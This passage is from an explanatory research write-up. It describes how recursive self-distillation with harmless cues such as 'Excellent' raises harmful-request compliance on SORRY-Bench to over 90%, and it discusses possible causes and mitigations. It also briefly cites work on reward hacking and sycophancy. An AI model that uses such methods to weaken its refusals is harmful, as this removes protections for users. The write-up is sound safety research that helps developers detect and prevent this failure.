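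3. One gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated model plays both roles for the next request.

With student-written text, the loss is

$$L_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

and with teacher-written text it is

$$L_{\text{off}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

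The bar means that the gradient step treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without this, the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the cue. The version with teacher-written text is off-policy but not strictly offline, because the current model writes a new answer for every update. The cue comes before the answer in that version, but in the on-policy version it comes after the student's answer, like a comment on it.

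Abdel Sadek and colleagues used "Excellent" and "I like Owls" as harmless cues. Adding either to a prompt left the initial models' compliance about the same or lowered it. The control cue was "Do not help with my request", which should not make a model less safe unless the training loop itself destroys refusals.

The models were tested on SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. On SORRY-Bench, a judge model labels each of 440 responses as a refusal or compliance. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3-14B scores 313 responses from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Neither test contains any of the training requests.

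### How far compliance rose

Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B. On-policy training with the same cue raised it to between 47% and 57%, and "I like Owls" brought Qwen3-14B to 73%. StrongREJECT scores also rose. With the control cue, the models stayed about as safe as before or became safer.

These are worst-case figures. For each run, Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the checkpoint that looked most misaligned on held-out questions, excluding models that produced broken text more than 5% of the time. They chose the control checkpoints the same way, and these were still no less safe than the initial models, which makes the control more convincing.

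The on-policy and main off-policy runs also differed in learning rate and number of updates, so the lower on-policy figures don't show that student-written text protects refusals. The main off-policy runs used learning rates three to five times as high, while the on-policy runs took 400 to 1,000 updates, compared with 60 to 120. Another experiment replaced some of the 20 harmful requests with random harmless prompts. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance for one training run per mixture.

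| Model | Training | Before | 75% harmful | 50% harmful | 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Off-policy | 31.1% | 88.3% | 83.6% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | On-policy | 31.1% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 14.0% |
| Phi-4 | Off-policy | 26.1% | 99.3% | 93.5% | 89.6% |
| Phi-4 | On-policy | 26.1% | 79.3% | 98.3% | 74.9% |

For Phi-4 with an even mixture, the two methods used the same learning rate and made a similar number of passes through the prompts, and on-policy training did slightly more damage. Harmless prompts gave little protection overall, as compliance rose in eleven of the twelve runs.

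The models trained only on harmful requests kept their scores on school mathematics and following instructions.

### Simulated users and larger models

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user, played by Qwen3-8B. One version of the user was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals. In on-policy training, the user praised each answer, including the early refusals. In off-policy training, the user said beforehand how they liked explanations presented. Qwen3-14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

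These users were less neutral than they sound. The on-policy user could only give positive comments, so once the model started to comply, the user praised that too. The off-policy user preferred a clear, useful explanation, which may favour compliance because it assumes that the model will explain something.

Larger models generally lost more of their refusals. With off-policy training and "Excellent", compliance fell for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters but rose by 64 points for one with 32 billion. Smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, which gives the student more to learn. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, similarly found that self-distillation's advantage over standard reinforcement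 learning grew with model size. But the loss of refusals may level off in larger models, since Qwen3-14B's compliance rose by about 66 points in the main experiment.

### Why a harmless cue might weaken refusals

A small effect can grow large when the teacher is updated between rounds. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with agreement 1% of the time, and the cue raises the odds of agreement by 50%. In each round, the student learns to match its teacher exactly.

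| Rounds | Agreement, frozen teacher | Agreement, teacher replaced every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 37% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 97% |

The bounds from imitation theory limit only the gap between a student and its current teacher, so they do not rule out a loss of refusals over many rounds of self-distillation. If each round can change the rate of harmful responses by one percentage point, sixty rounds can change it by sixty points.

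An appendix to the paper tests whether the repetition matters. Cloning the first 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance, and off-policy distillation from a frozen copy of the initial model did not raise it. However, the frozen copy also kept supplying the same 20 answers, so this test removed both the changing teacher and the fresh text. In the full loop, an updated model can start to write unsafe answers, which then become training text. Having the updated model write the answers while a frozen one scores them would separate the effect of fresh text from that of a changing teacher.

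The arithmetic above also assumes that the cue makes a model more compliant, but neither harmless cue had this effect on the initial models. Accumulation alone therefore does not explain why the models became less safe rather than safer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of a response's first tokens and that the loop amplifies this change. In one Qwen3-14B run, the KL divergence from the initial model grew during training and was largest at the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training often changes little beyond those tokens. A cue that favours an opening other than the usual refusal might therefore weaken refusals even if it doesn't favour compliance.

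The control cue fits this account because it makes refusal openings more likely. The earlier EOPSA experiment also fits, since replacing the teacher every 100 updates made students safer when the teacher was instructed to refuse. A more direct test would be to leave the first few tokens out of the loss and check whether compliance still rises.

Phi-4's own answers might also have contributed. Many began by offering help and then turned to something harmless, such as how to protect one's own accounts. Training could have strengthened the offer of help while removing the turn to something harmless. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B became just as compliant even though nearly all of its first answers were short refusals.

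### How closely this resembles real training

A developer would have little reason to distil the word "Excellent" into a model or to train repeatedly on the same 20 harmful requests. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only randomly chosen harmless prompts, the models did not become misaligned. Harmless prompts selected to cause misalignment did cause it, so harmless data do not guarantee safety, but misalignment seems much less likely to happen by accident.

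Developers also have a reason to restrain a moving teacher. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model to solve programming problems, with the current model as a teacher that also saw feedback such as error messages. With no restraint on the teacher, training eventually became unstable, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher. Accuracy was slightly higher with a restrained teacher, either a slow-moving average of past students (49.3%) or a blend of the current and initial models (50.6%).

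Using a blend of the initial and current models as the teacher could also limit the loss of refusals. In the example above, agreement would level off at about 2.2% if the teacher's log-odds of agreement, before the cue is added, were halfway between those of the two models. A moving-average teacher would only slow the rise, because it eventually follows the student.

Repeated self-distillation can also fail in more realistic tasks, although the known failures concern ability rather than safety. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on household tasks over three cycles. The teacher saw a summary of each completed attempt, and the student replaced the teacher only at the end of a cycle. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in unfamiliar houses under OEL, an existing method, with and without the paper's repair.

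| Method | Before | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 57.0% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Part of the problem was that students became worse teachers. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate with the summaries provided fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third. ReSAIL adds a loss that keeps the model's behaviour with the summary close to the previous teacher's. With this added loss, the success rate rose from 58.9% to 70.3%. A similar loss might protect refusals. If the model's behaviour with the cue never changed, the agreement rate in the example would stop rising after one round.

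Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, also found that on-policy gains faded over repeated rounds, this time in web research. Off-policy training was more stable, which is the reverse of the main safety results. But their off-policy students trained only on successful teacher runs, so every round included an outside check. The refusal experiments had no such check on whether answers were still safe.

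A more ordinary form of self-training may do less harm to refusals. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested models trained on the majority answer among their own attempts. Three repeats of the same refusal test on the same stored models gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the −11.5-point change was statistically significant. The data rule out a change of more than about 11 points, but a smaller loss could still matter.

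Self-training can remove some bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave 108 models various flaws and then trained them to be more consistent with themselves. This usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy. They argue that such training strengthens stable behaviours and weakens fragile ones. Refusals that depend on a few opening tokens might be fragile too.

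### Comparison with model collapse

Repeated training on model output can also cause model collapse, a loss of diversity over successive generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* how rare outputs disappear first and the model later settles on a narrow range. The main cause is limited sampling. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, and a model trained only on those samples then has no evidence of it.

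Collapse by itself should have made refusals more common, because they were already the usual response to the training requests. Cloning the 20 safe answers did make refusals slightly more common. Recursive self-distillation with a cue instead made a rare response the usual one.

The misaligned models also remained fluent and capable, whereas *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as always involving worse performance. After long enough training, the models did start to produce nonsense or repeat the cue. They had already lost many of their refusals by then, so watching for broken text would have caught the problem too late.

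Keeping old data might help with both problems. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume that developers discard all earlier data after each generation. But recursive self-distillation does discard earlier data, since each update uses only an answer from the current model. A developer could keep training on the initial model's refusals throughout, much as DAgger keeps labels from earlier rounds. Whether those refusals would outweigh the effect of the cue is untested.
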